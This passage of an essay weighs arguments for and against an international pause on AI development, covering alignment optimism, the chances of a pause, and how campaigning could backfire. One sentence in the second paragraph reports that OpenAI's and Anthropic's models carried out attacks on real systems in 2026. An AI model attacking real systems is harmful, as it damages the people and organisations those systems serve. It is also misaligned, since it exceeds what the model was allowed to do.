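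Someone who thinks alignment is easy has a reason to reject every pause, however well designed, because any pause has drawbacks and they see little or no danger for it to remove. If the risk from AI is 1%, even a pause that eliminated it would be worth at most about 16 months of delay to people alive now, at the current death rate. For humanity as a whole, the limit would be about ten years at Carlsmith's rate.

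Barnett was optimistic about alignment in 2023. He thought GPT-4 understood human morality about as well as an ordinary adult, and he said it wouldn't surprise him if most advanced AIs turned out to be more ethical than most people. He agreed that a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he didn't think the evidence for such a catastrophe was nearly strong enough. Much of his case against a long pause therefore depends on his optimism about AI. The attacks that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models carried out on real systems in 2026 make that optimism harder to share, though they don't come close to proving that catastrophe is likely.

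The objection that AI is already safe enough gives people who are pessimistic about AI risk no reason to oppose a pause. But they should be at least as worried as optimists that a pause would backfire by increasing the danger it is meant to reduce, for example by giving the lead to a careless rival.

Carlsmith suggests asking people who dismiss the danger of AI what they would think of restraint if they came to believe in the danger. Some would support a pause. Belrose, who thinks alignment is going well, probably wouldn't, because she also thinks a pause would make AI more dangerous. That objection would still need an answer even if she were proved wrong about how alignment is going.

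### Unlikely to happen, or harmful if it did

The common objection that China or Washington would never agree to a pause is a prediction about whether one will happen. A pause could be very unlikely and still be an excellent idea.

Barnett says the difficulty of coordinating every country counts against an indefinite pause, whether it means that the pause would fail or that enforcing it would do great harm. Both possibilities do make the pause less attractive, but a critic can't count both in full against the same pause. If countries abandon it after three years, it won't produce a police state that lasts for centuries.

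The two objections also call for different responses. Someone who thinks a pause would be harmful should be glad that it is unlikely and oppose it if its chances improve. Someone who thinks a pause would be good but unlikely should ask how much their effort could improve its chances. Carlsmith thinks even ambitious international pauses are likely enough, and valuable enough, to deserve serious work. He borrows the example of the Second World War, when the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people, to show what governments can do once they take a threat seriously. He also warns that assuming a rival will refuse can make refusal more likely.

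A campaign for a pause can do harm even if it doesn't get the pause it wants. Bostrom worries that nobody will listen to the next warning if governments ignore calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows. The campaign might also draw governments' attention to how powerful AI could be and make them race harder. Another danger is dilution, where campaigners ask for a strong pause and get a weak one. Supporters have to take these risks into account even if the treaty they want would be entirely good.

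One commenter on Barnett's essay thought an indefinite pause was the wrong goal but that campaigning for one would do more good than harm. Barnett objected that people shouldn't campaign for something bad while expecting to fail and hoping to get something better along the way. He put the chance of such a pause being adopted at 10% to 50%. If that estimate is right, his objection is clearly correct, because it would be dangerous to campaign for a pause without wanting it.
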